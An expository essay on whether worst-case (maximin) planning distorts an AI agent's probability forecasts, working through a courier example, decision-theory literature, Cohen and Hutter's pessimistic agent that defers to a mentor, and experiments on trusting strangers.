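# Whether planning for the worst case distorts an AI agent's predictions

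## Acting as if the worst will happen, and predicting that it will

Worst-case planning is a way for an AI agent to choose actions when it does not know how the world works. An agent here is any program that receives observations, takes actions and gets payoffs, numbers that measure how well things went. Most agents rank their options by expected payoff, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. A worst-case planner ranks each option by how badly it could plausibly turn out. Designers tend to use this approach when errors would do serious harm and data are scarce. The resulting agent behaves as if the world, or the people in it, were working against it.

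An agent can act as if the worst will happen without predicting that it will. Someone who insures a house against fire does not expect it to burn. But the same calculation often produces both an agent's caution and its predictions, so pessimism meant to make the agent cautious can end up in its predictions. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the predictions for something other than choosing the agent's actions.

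### The maximin rule and a courier

To plan, the agent needs a *world model*, a rule that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. Several models usually fit what the agent has seen. A Bayesian agent starts with a weight on each model (the *prior*). After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The updated weights are the *posterior*. A *forecast* is the probability the agent gives to an event, for a stated action, on the evidence it has. The Bayesian agent forecasts by averaging its models' probabilities, weighted by the posterior.

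A worst-case planner also needs a *plausible set*: the collection of world models it has not ruled out and takes into account when it chooses. For each policy (a plan that fixes what to do in every situation), some model in the set gives the lowest expected payoff. That model is the policy's *worst-case model*. The *maximin rule* picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in M}\ V_m(\pi)$$

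where $M$ is the plausible set and $V_m(\pi)$ is the expected payoff of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is true.

The rule comes from statistics. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, recommended it for an experimenter who has no prior or does not know it. He counted losses, so his version minimises the maximum loss, which is equivalent. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, later showed that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms acts as if they rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors.

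Suppose an agent can rely on a courier for a job or do it alone. Relying on the courier gives a reward of 1 if the courier cooperates and 0 if the courier sabotages the job. Going alone gives a certain reward of 0.5. The agent's plausible set contains two models of the courier.

| | Weight | Chance of sabotage | Payoff from relying | Payoff from going alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.5 |
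| Model B | 0.1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Average over the posterior | | 7.8% | 0.922 | 0.5 |

The forecast probability of sabotage is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%. An expected-payoff agent relies on the courier because doing so has an expected payoff of 0.922, compared with 0.5 for going alone. A maximin agent goes alone because relying on the courier has an expected payoff of only 0.40 under model B.

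Suppose someone now asks the maximin agent how likely sabotage is if it relies on the courier. Its evidence supports an answer of 7.8%. If it answers "60%", it has used the worst-case model instead of its posterior. This is a *leak*, a change in a forecast caused by pessimism or payoffs rather than by evidence.

The leak does not affect the choice in this example, because the agent goes alone either way, but it causes errors when the forecast is used for other purposes. An insurer covering a loss of 1 would need a premium of at least 0.078 on the sound forecast and 0.60 on the leaked one. A second planner that takes the 60% as an input and adds its own safety margin counts the same caution twice.

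Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker, however, has a set of priors with no weights over them, so it can't produce the 7.8% estimate. At most it could give a range, from 2% to 60%. The courier agent does have weights, so it has a single estimate, and any change in that estimate can be observed.

### What choices reveal about beliefs

An observer who sees only that the agent went alone learns little about its forecast. The expected payoff of relying is 1 minus the probability of sabotage, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff would also go alone if it put that probability above 50%. A maximin agent that forecasts a 7.8% chance of sabotage and an expected-payoff agent that forecasts 55% both go alone.

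Wald's theory explains why this ambiguity is so general. Wald treated a decision as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The experimenter picks a decision rule and "Nature" picks the true state of the world. If Nature picks at random, the probabilities it uses amount to a prior. A prior is *least favourable* if it makes the experimenter's best achievable result as bad as possible. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a worst-case solution is also the solution that an expected-payoff agent would choose if it believed a least favourable prior. A pessimistic belief could therefore usually also explain a worst-case choice.

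In the courier example, let $q$ be the weight on model B. Relying has an expected value of $0.98 - 0.58q$, which falls to 0.5 when $q$ is about 0.83. At lower weights the agent can do better than 0.5 by relying, while at higher weights its best option is to go alone and get 0.5. No prior can push the agent's best expected value below 0.5, so every weight on B from about 0.83 to 1 is least favourable. The matching forecasts of sabotage run from 50% to 60%. The equivalence therefore doesn't pick out a single pessimistic belief or show that the agent holds one.

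There are also decisions with no matching belief. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) gives the standard conditions that guarantee one: finitely many models, a Nature that can play any prior, and a decision maker who may randomise. With infinitely many options on each side, there may be no matching belief. In Wald's example, two players each name a whole number and the larger wins. Whatever strategy one player adopts, random or not, an opponent who knew it could name a number big enough to win almost every time.

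The courier example shows how the least favourable prior differs from the worst-case model. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures*, Nature sometimes moves second, knowing the decision rule, and picks the prior that is worst for that rule. Nature would pick model B if the agent relied, but its choice makes no difference if the agent goes alone, because both models then give 0.5. The 60% therefore applies to relying, the option the agent turned down.

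Wald wrote that we can hardly say Nature wants to hurt the experimenter, but that it is perhaps not unreasonable to "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". *Objective and Subjective Rationality* makes the separation between acting and predicting explicit by building two rankings from one set of priors. One ranking prefers an option only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set, and the other compares worst cases. In the courier example, relying does better under model A and going alone does better under model B, so the unanimous ranking doesn't settle the choice and the worst-case ranking does. The agent can follow this procedure without believing that B is true.

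Observing several of an agent's choices narrows down what it might believe. Gilboa and Schmeidler open with a thought experiment from Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and people are told nothing about the mix in urn B. They typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these choices. Preferring urn A for a bet on black implies believing that black has a less than 50% chance in urn B, and preferring it for a bet on red implies believing the same of red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

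We can test the courier agent the same way, by offering it a choice between a sure 0.5 and a contract with the payoffs reversed, which pays 1 if the courier sabotages the job and 0 if the courier cooperates. An expected-payoff agent that believes sabotage is 60% likely takes the contract. The maximin agent refuses, because the worst-case model for this contract is model A, under which its expected payoff is 0.02. An agent that strictly prefers the sure 0.5 to both the original contract and the reversed one cannot be acting on one fixed forecast.

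Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, distinguishes a pessimist from a worst-case chooser by whether Nature moves before or after them. For the pessimist, Nature has already chosen the state, taking the pessimist's interests into account, so the pessimist treats having something to lose as evidence that the state is a bad one. For the worst-case chooser, Nature moves after the choice and can respond to it.

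The observer still can't infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. An agent that forms a new belief for every option, always the worst one for that option, and then maximises expected payoff would also refuse both offers. It computes the same values as the maximin agent in every decision, so no number of choices between such options will distinguish the two. They differ only in what they would answer if asked about the courier. The maximin agent would always say 7.8%, while the other would say 60% or 2%, depending on which deal is on the table.

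Distorted beliefs can also lead to the same behavior as unusual preferences. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), a person who inflates the odds of good outcomes behaves exactly like an unbiased person with different payoffs. Hansen and Sargent (2004) give a numerical example in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. A consumer who distrusts a forecast of future income saves just as much as one who trusts the forecast but is slightly more patient (a discount factor of 0.9995 rather than 0.9971). An observer couldn't tell the two consumers apart from their savings alone, but could from a wider range of choices, since they would put different prices on risky assets.

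The overlap extends to the formulas. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, models a person whose beliefs depend on what is at stake:

$$\pi_f(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{\psi f(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that someone with nothing at stake would give to state $s$, and $f(s)$ is the payoff in that state. The number $\psi$ is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist, and zero for someone whose beliefs ignore payoffs. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* starts instead with a decision maker who worries that a prior over models may be wrong and lets an imaginary opponent alter it, subject to a penalty. The opponent does best by multiplying each model's weight by $e^{-U/\xi}$, where $U$ is the expected utility under that model and $\xi$ sets the size of the penalty (a small $\xi$ means a very cautious decision maker). Setting $\psi = -1/\xi$ and treating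 models as states gives the expression above.

Applied to relying on the courier with $\xi = 0.2$, it raises the weight on model B from 10% to about 67%, and the implied chance of sabotage from 7.8% to about 41%. In Mayraz's model, the person believes the 41%. For Hansen and Sargent, the 41% is a by-product of ranking options, and the agent keeps its baseline prior. So the mathematics of an agent doesn't settle whether its predictions are distorted either, unless we also know which of the two probabilities it uses when it predicts.

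### The payoff test

The *payoff test* examines directly whether a forecast depends on things that should not affect it. The test holds the evidence and the action fixed, changes only the payoffs or the degree of pessimism, and checks whether the forecast changes.

Suppose the agent's payoff from sabotage is now −10 instead of 0. Relying on the courier then has an expected payoff of 0.922 − 0.78 = 0.142, so even an agent that maximizes expected payoff goes alone. Its choice has changed, but its forecast of sabotage is still 7.8%, so this is ordinary prudence and not a leak. If the payoffs are reversed so that the agent gains from sabotage, an agent that reads its forecasts off the worst-case model lowers its forecast of sabotage from 60% to 2%, even though it has learned nothing new about the courier.

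Changing the payoffs is not always enough to show whether the decision rule is distorting the agent's prediction. An agent that answers 60% regardless of the stakes would pass that test, so the designer also has to vary how pessimistic the rule is. If the answer falls to 7.8% when the designer replaces the maximin rule with expected payoff, the rule was distorting the prediction. If it stays at 60%, the agent may have a pessimistic prior, which may well be a mistake but isn't caused by the rule.

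The test has to hold the action fixed because payoffs affect what the agent does, and different actions have different consequences. If the job fails 7.8% of the time with the courier and 1% of the time without, an agent that switches to going alone when the stakes rise will correctly lower its forecast of failure. The test therefore has to compare the agent's forecasts of failure if it relies on the courier, before and after the stakes change.

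The test also has to ask about the right action. Predictions about what follows the actions an agent takes are *on-path*, and predictions about what would follow the actions it avoids are *off-path*. For an agent that goes alone, sabotage by the courier is an off-path event. Going alone yields 0.5 under both models, so worst-case planning can't distort the agent's answer about that option. Asking only about the plan it chose would therefore fail to reveal a leaky agent.

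Cases where other people respond to the payoffs don't count, because there the payoffs are evidence of what those people will do. If the parcel holds diamonds and the courier knows it, sabotage is more likely, and a good forecaster should say so. The tester therefore has to change what the agent stands to gain or lose without changing anything the courier sees or cares about. A related difficulty is that a *report*, meaning a forecast the agent states to someone, is itself an action and can have consequences. A courier who hears "60%" may behave differently afterwards.

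Economists have run tests of this form on people. Mayraz (2013) showed 145 students charts of wheat prices and paid them partly for accurately predicting a later price. "Farmers" earned more if that price was high, and "bakers" earned more if it was low. The charts came from old stock prices, so the students' stakes couldn't affect the outcome. Farmers predicted £10,118 on average and bakers £9,728, a gap in the direction of wishful thinking that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0016). The students had some reason to report predictions that differed from their beliefs. A risk-averse farmer does better by naming a low price, so that the accuracy bonus arrives when the harvest sells badly. This incentive would narrow the gap Mayraz found, so it can't explain it, but in another design it could easily create a gap or hide one.

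The result has not held up well. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, note that a later replication found apparent pessimism instead. Their own five experiments, with 1,714 participants, asked people to identify which of two patterns was on a screen when one of them could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. The shock depended on the pattern shown, not on the answer, which is the control the payoff test needs. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them. This wishful thinking disappeared when the stakes were gains instead of losses, and some pessimism took its place. A payoff test on an AI agent should therefore probably include both gains and losses, because a single change of payoffs could miss a leak or get its direction wrong.

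Language models have been given partial versions of this test. *OptimismBench* (2026) asks a model for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails. The two should add up to 100%. Of 16 models, 14 leaned towards success, and only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards failure. The test varies which outcome the question names but not the model's own stakes, so it can detect unequal treatment of good and bad outcomes but can't show that payoffs cause it.

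*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines how models turn probabilities into actions. It presents decisions with identical payoffs in three ways (as a probability threshold, as penalties for each kind of error, and as a bet) and estimates how confident a model has to be before it acts. The confidence required changes with the presentation in weaker models, but this effect is largely absent in the strongest ones. At least for weaker models, a change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a change in forecast, and a tester needs to measure the two separately.

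### Where pessimism can enter

An agent that predicts and acts has many parts, and pessimism in any of them can produce the same cautious behaviour. How the pessimism affects the agent's forecasts depends on which part it is in.

- Choice is the simplest place. The agent keeps its posterior and consults the worst case only when it ranks policies, as in a pessimistic agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed.
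- Caution also affects the data an agent gathers. If it always goes alone, it never sees what the courier would have done, and a mistaken off-path forecast can last indefinitely. By the definition above this is not a leak, since the agent is responding correctly to lopsided evidence. Experiments on trusting strangers put people in this position.
- The updating rule may itself refer to payoffs, so that the same observation shifts the weights differently depending on what is at stake. This is a live question in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of probability distributions.
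- In the forecasting step, a designer can distort the prediction on purpose and hand it to an otherwise ordinary planner. Robust control, the design of controllers that tolerate errors in their models, offers examples.
- A report can go wrong while the forecast behind it is sound, if the agent chooses its words by the maximin rule too. The clearest case is a worst-case decision maker whom someone asks for a probability.
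- Many agents learn values, meaning estimates of the total payoff that follows each action, and never represent the chance of sabotage at all. Conservative Q-learning puts its pessimism into those estimates. It is a method for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour with no new trials.
- An agent may instead learn a world model, and the training can push that model towards bad outcomes. RAMBO, another offline method, works this way. Here the pessimism sits inside the very thing that makes the predictions.
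- Finally, there is the agent's model of other players. Some game programs treat every other player as an enemy, and a language model that judges whether people mean harm can have a similar slant. In the courier example, this would be an agent with no model A.

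## A pessimistic agent that keeps an ordinary posterior: Cohen and Hutter's proposal

Pessimism distorts an agent's predictions least when the agent uses the worst case only to choose its actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers hadn't thought of. No real computer could run the agent in full generality, but every step is an explicit formula, so it is easy to see where the pessimism enters.

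### How the agent works

At each timestep the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and gives each one a positive prior weight. Each model predicts observations and rewards, and its predictions can depend on the whole history, so the list can include models of worlds that change permanently after some event.

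The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{\leq t}) = \frac{p_\nu(t)\; w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'} p_{\nu'}(t)\; w(\nu' \mid h_{<t})}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $h_{\leq t}$ also includes step $t$. The weight of model $\nu$ starts at its prior, $w(\nu)$. $p_\nu(t)$ is the probability the model assigned to the observation and reward at step $t$, given $h_{<t}$ and the action the agent took.

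Next the agent builds its plausible set. It ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ "95% pessimistic". A higher $\beta$ lets in less probable models, which can only lower the worst case. The agent then applies the maximin rule to this set, $M_t^\beta$:

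$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

$V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward from policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting for less. A policy's *pessimistic value* is its lowest $V_\nu^\pi$ over the models in the set. The agent recomputes the set and the plan at every step.

A planner like this avoids anything it knows little about, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for it. The agent keeps a separate posterior over the policies the mentor might be following and updates it only when the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight, and calculates the value that policy would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's best pessimistic value by more than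 a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the best pessimistic value is zero.

This design therefore still uses the full posterior. A model that is too improbable for the plausible set can still be drawn.

### Beta never enters the update

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent updates its weights by a rule that contains neither $\beta$ nor a minimum. Two agents with the same prior and history therefore have the same weights and make the same forecasts, however pessimistic each is. Cohen and Hutter remark that, judging by the maximin formula, "it looks as though the pessimistic agent believes there is an adversary", but the update rule shows that it holds no such belief.

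The update does use rewards, but only as data. A reward of 0.3 raises the weight of the models that made 0.3 likely, whether 0.3 is good or bad news. Altering past rewards would therefore alter the evidence. A payoff test can avoid this by changing only how much future rewards count, for example through the discount factor, which sets how quickly their value falls with delay. This can change the agent's plan but not its posterior.

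The agent chooses its set of plausible models by weight alone, so payoffs matter only when it looks for the minimum within that set. The design grew out of an earlier optimistic agent by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which takes a maximum over models instead of a minimum. Given the same models, weights and history, the two agents would make the same predictions but choose different actions.

In the courier example, model A (a 2% chance of sabotage) has a weight of 0.9 and model B (60%) has a weight of 0.1. Going alone yields 0.5.

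| | Models in the set | Pessimistic value of relying | Choice | Forecast of sabotage from the full posterior | Chance of sabotage in the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.85$ | A | 0.98 | Rely | 7.8% | 2% |
| $\beta = 0.95$ | A and B | 0.40 | Go alone | 7.8% | 60% |
| $\beta = 0.95$, after one cooperative delivery | A | 0.98 | Rely | 4.5% | 2% |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent needs to consider only model A, and it relies on the courier. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent must also consider model B, and it goes alone. Its forecast is 7.8% in both cases, so it passes the part of the payoff test that varies the degree of pessimism.

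The last column shows the forecasts a designer would get by mistakenly reading them off the model the agent plans with. The 60% is too high, which is the familiar leak from worst-case planning. The 2% is too low because a small plausible set leaves out a doubt that the agent has. A leak from worst-case planning can therefore also make a forecast too optimistic.

Cohen and Hutter don't have their agent make forecasts, so a designer who wanted one would have to add a step that averages over the full posterior. This would be easy because one routine in their pseudocode already computes the weights from the prior and the history, and uses $\beta$ only to decide how far down the list of models to go. The planning routine would give poor predictions because it takes a new minimum over the models at every step of the imagined future. Its worst case can follow model A on one day and model B on the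 next, so the resulting world may not match any model on the list.

### On-path, even the worst-case model learns

Cohen and Hutter use a result they call the Merging of Top Opinions lemma to show that the forecasts become accurate, since keeping pessimism out of the update doesn't ensure this. According to the lemma, the *total variation distance* between the truth and the worst predictor in the plausible set shrinks to zero with probability 1 as evidence accumulates. This distance is the largest difference between two models' probabilities for any future event.

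The proof starts from Hutter's earlier result that, if the true model is on the list, every other model either converges to the same predictions as the true one or loses all its weight in the limit. Cohen and Hutter then prove that the limiting weights add up to one, so no weight is lost to an endless succession of untested models. A finite group of models that keep their weight must therefore eventually hold more than $\beta$ of the total. From some point on, every model in the plausible set belongs to such a group, and the predictions of all these models have converged to those of the true model. The proof requires $\beta$ to be less than 1 because a set containing the entire infinite list could always contain some models that were still wrong.

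For this agent, the lemma covers predictions about what follows its actual behaviour, including the steps where the mentor acts. The worst-case model belongs to the plausible set, so it too eventually makes these predictions correctly. Even a leaky agent that took its forecasts from that model would therefore eventually get them right. But the lemma gives no rate of convergence, so this could take a very long time.

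The lemma is also weaker than it sounds, because models can merge without agreeing about much. For example, if a courier agent always goes alone, and models A and B both predict a payoff of 0.5 for going alone, they agree perfectly on-path from the first day. They still differ by 58 percentage points on what the courier would do.

A second lemma, Almost On-Policy Convergence, extends the result to actions that the agent takes only some of the time. Suppose that, at infinitely many timesteps, the agent's behaviour from then on gives every action at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the probability that some other policy would give it. Then, at those timesteps, all the models in the plausible set come to predict correctly what the other policy would lead to over any fixed number of steps. This is because an error of size $d$ in predicting the next $k$ steps under the other policy implies an error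 of at least $c^k d$ in predicting them under the agent's actual behaviour, and errors about actual behaviour shrink to zero.

That factor shrinks fast. Suppose the mentor steps in and orders a delivery 5% of the time, and the models are within 0.01 of the truth about what the agent actually does. Their predictions about relying on the courier once can still be off by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. For relying on it twice in a row, the limit is 0.01/0.0025 = 4, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The predictions still converge in the long run, but only if the mentor keeps ordering deliveries, and Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Once the mentor stops stepping in, the agent gets no data to test its predictions about actions that only the mentor would have chosen.

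### Events the agent avoids

Suppose the agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is going alone, and the mentor orders one delivery, which the courier completes. Model A gave this a probability of 0.98 and model B gave it 0.40. The new weight on B is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.40}{0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.040}{0.922} \approx 4.3\%$$

Model A now has 95.7%, which is more than $\beta = 0.95$, so B drops out of the plausible set and the agent starts to rely on the courier. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ would need three cooperative deliveries. B hasn't been refuted and still contributes to the forecast, which is 4.5% rather than the 2% that A alone would give.

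If nobody orders a delivery, the two models give the same probability to everything the agent sees. The agent therefore multiplies both weights by the same numbers, so B stays at 10% and the forecast stays at 7.8%, even after a thousand solo jobs. If model A is true, the forecast is almost four times too high and will remain so. The agent's pessimism keeps it from getting the evidence that would correct the forecast, although this isn't a leak. An expected-payoff agent would have relied on the courier on the first day and obtained that evidence.

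The agent won't run the experiment itself. If B is true, each delivery yields 0.1 less on average than going alone, and learning that B is true can't recover the loss, since going alone is already the best option under B. The worst-case calculation therefore assigns no value to what the agent might learn from a trial.

Whether the error gets corrected depends on the mentor. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would rely on the courier. With probability 0.9 it draws model A, under which the mentor's policy is worth 0.98 and its own is worth 0.5. It then defers if the random margin is below the difference, 0.48. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, an example Cohen and Hutter use, the chance of that is 24%. If the agent draws model B, the mentor's policy is worth only 0.40, so it doesn't defer. The chance of deferring is 0.9 × 24% = 21.6% per job, and with one job a day, a delivery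 will probably come within about a week. If the agent is instead certain that the mentor would also go alone, it never defers and the error is permanent.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, Theorem 11, depends on exactly this kind of permanence. It concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. The event can be anything that a program within the agent's computing limits could detect, and nobody has to tell the agent what it is. The theorem puts a ceiling on the probability that the agent ever causes $E$ before the mentor does:

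$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true world model and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter construct a false twin of the true model. The twin $\mu_E$ agrees with $\mu$ about everything until $E$ happens, and after that it predicts a reward of zero forever. Until $E$ happens, both models give the same probability to every observation and reward, so Bayes' rule can't separate them:

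$$\frac{w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t})}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})} = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)} = c_E$$

If $\beta$ is high enough, the plausible set can't reach its required weight without including the twin. Any plan that causes $E$ right away then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent itself doesn't cause $E$. Unless the mentor does, the agent gets no evidence that the twin is wrong, so the twin keeps it safe at the next step in the same way.

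For example, suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1% and the twin with 0.1%, so that $c_E$ is 0.1. Then $\beta$ must be at least 0.99995 to keep the chance that the agent causes $E$ below 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest beginning with a long period in which the mentor takes all the actions. If this raises the true model's weight to 50% without $E$ happening, the twin's weight rises to 5%, and a $\beta$ of 0.9975 is enough.

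The twin's weight has grown fiftyfold on evidence unrelated to $E$, because any data that support the truth support the twin equally. An agent can therefore grow more worried about an untried action as it learns more about everything else, and an observer might well mistake this for a leak. The payoff test correctly shows no leak, because changing $\beta$ while keeping the history fixed doesn't change the forecast.

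A model that agrees with the truth until $E$ and then predicts the maximum reward forever also keeps its relative weight, for the same reason. The forecast averages over both kinds of model, and the prior determines which kind counts for more. So the agent's forecast about $E$ is mostly uninformed, and not necessarily pessimistic. The agent treats bad possibilities differently from good ones only when it chooses an action.

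In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) find the same effect in a Bayesian predictor without pessimism. The predictor learns to imitate a trusted person from a record of that person's actions. For every model of the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event and then predicts reward-maximising actions. The two models keep the same relative weight until the event happens, however long the record is. New events do not run out, and they prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In an experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B similarly tended not to rule out simple behaviours in unfamiliar situations. Ignorance about untried events thus comes from Bayesian prediction in general, and pessimism adds to it because the agent leaves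 more events untried.

Trying everything would remove the agent's ignorance, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed the danger of doing so in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. As Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) summarise the result in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Some wrong off-path forecasts are therefore probably worth tolerating.

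### What the proofs assume

The convergence results require the true world model to be on the agent's list of world models and the mentor's true policy to be on the list of mentor policies. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first condition is harmless if the list contains every computable world, but then nobody can calculate the posterior. The performance results also require real rewards to stay above some fixed positive number, so the courier's 0 for sabotage would have to be, say, 0.01. Theorem 11 requires the list of world models to contain the false twins.

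If the truth is missing from the list, the agent's forecasts may never become accurate, even on-path. Pessimism still doesn't distort them, because $\beta$ doesn't appear in the update. The separation between choosing and predicting follows from how the agent is built and doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It does require the ordinary Bayes' rule, which infra-Bayesianism replaces with a different update rule.

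### Later versions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary posterior and use the worst case to limit risk in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* For a proposed action, they find the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, and treat that theory's predicted probability as an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In the courier example, the products are 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% for model A and 0.1 × 60% = 6% for model B, so the bound on sabotage is model B's 60%. The leaked forecast was also 60%, but here the number is correctly labelled as a bound, and the posterior still gives a forecast of 7.8%.

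After two cooperative deliveries, model A has the larger product and the bound falls to 2%. That bound would be wrong if B were true, and a type B courier has a 16% chance of cooperating twice. Their guarantee for independent observations therefore holds only once there are enough data, and it too requires the true model to have some prior weight.

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the minimum over models. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, a large negative number, while real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent expects high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

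Their proof gives a minimum probability that the agent must assign to disaster after a novel event, and this minimum doesn't depend on $L$. Raising $L$ makes the agent more cautious because the same probability of disaster then lowers its expected reward more. The prior itself is pessimistic in one respect, since it gives weight to rewards that never occur, but Ebtekar and Cohen bound this effect on-path. If we add up the probability the agent gives at each step to a negative reward on the next step, the expected total over its whole life is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. If the true model's starting weight $w(\mu)$ is one in a thousand, this bound is about 6.9, so on average the agent can give disaster a 10% chance or more on at most 69 steps. The 2020 paper had no finite bound of this kind.

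The agent does make one false assumption when it plans, that no mentor will ever take over. The assumption affects its estimate of its own future rewards but not its posterior. Like its predecessor, the agent isn't computable.

Versions designed to run in practice have so far lost some of the original agent's structure. In an Oxford thesis, Cohen (2023) developed a fast Gaussian process as a step towards usable pessimism. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity together with the uncertainty around it. Cohen's version significantly outperformed other methods of similar speed on standard regression tests. It at least keeps the estimate and the uncertainty separate, so a planner can use a cautious value without overwriting the prediction.

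The software project *pessimistic agents* replaces the posterior over world models with a range of estimates of each action's total future reward, and acts on a low estimate from that range. Its developers list a version for small problems as finished and a neural-network version as work in progress. Because such an agent never represents sabotage as an event, it makes no forecast of sabotage that pessimism could distort.

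Cohen's post *safety cases for pessimism* also sketches a version for modern machine learning. An adversary trains a world model to make the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then learns its policy inside this model. Cohen suggests limiting the pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie, to reduce its drawbacks. Even then, the sketch contains only one world model, and the adversary chooses it based on payoffs. Changing the payoffs would change the model's predictions on the same data, so it would fail the payoff test. A designer who wanted sound forecasts from such a system would have to train a second world model without the adversary.

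## Distrust that is never tested: experiments on trusting strangers

Cohen and Hutter's agent can keep a wrong forecast about the courier forever, because it gets no evidence about deliveries it never orders. Similarly, people who refuse to trust a stranger don't find out whether the stranger would have let them down. Psychologists have measured how wrong people's forecasts about strangers are, and what happens when an experimenter supplies the missing evidence.

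### The trust game

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer's *Trust versus Rationality* describes a game in which a participant receives $5 and can keep it or give it to a stranger. If the participant gives it away, the $5 grows to $20, and the stranger either returns $10 or keeps everything. Giving the money away earns more on average than keeping it if strangers return $10 more than half the time. In two early studies, participants put the chance of getting $10 back at 45% and 59%, but 79% and 90% of strangers returned it.

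Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether one-sided feedback explains the gap. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one. One group learned a person's decision only if they had trusted that person, as in ordinary life. A second group learned every person's decision, and a third group got no feedback.

Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, reports that the experiment used 120 participants and 56 videos, and that a stake of €7.50 grew to €30 if the participant handed it over. Participants thought that 52% of the people in the videos would share the winnings, but 80% did. Trusting has an expected payoff of €7.80 if 52% share, barely more than the €7.50 from refusing, and €12 if 80% share.

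Participants who always got feedback raised their estimate to 71%, handed over the money 70.1% of the time, and became more trusting as the experiment went on. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found that this group was less cynical than either of the others. So people who got feedback only after trusting did not correct their estimates as well as those who got full feedback, even though they must have seen many people keep their word. This may be because these participants credited their own skill in picking whom to trust, and learned nothing about the people they had turned down.

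A news item from Psychologie Aktuell, *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, describes a rival explanation for the low estimates, in which people underestimate others to avoid costly mistakes. That would be a leak, because the cost of a mistake would be lowering the forecast. The experiment counts against this being the whole explanation, since the stakes were the same for everyone and estimates rose when only the feedback changed. But even with full feedback, the estimate was 9 percentage points too low, and a leak could account for some of that. Paying participants for accurate estimates made no difference, which suggests that they believed the numbers they gave. But it doesn't settle whether there was a leak, because the payment didn't change what they stood to lose by trusting. A payoff test would show participants the same videos with different amounts of money at risk.

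This group has repeatedly found that people underestimate strangers. There is much less evidence for the effect of feedback, and it seems to come mainly from this one experiment.

### Why caution protects a false belief

In game theory, a *self-confirming equilibrium* is a stable situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the player observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about options the player never tries. A *Nash equilibrium* is stricter because each player's choice must be best against what the others actually do.

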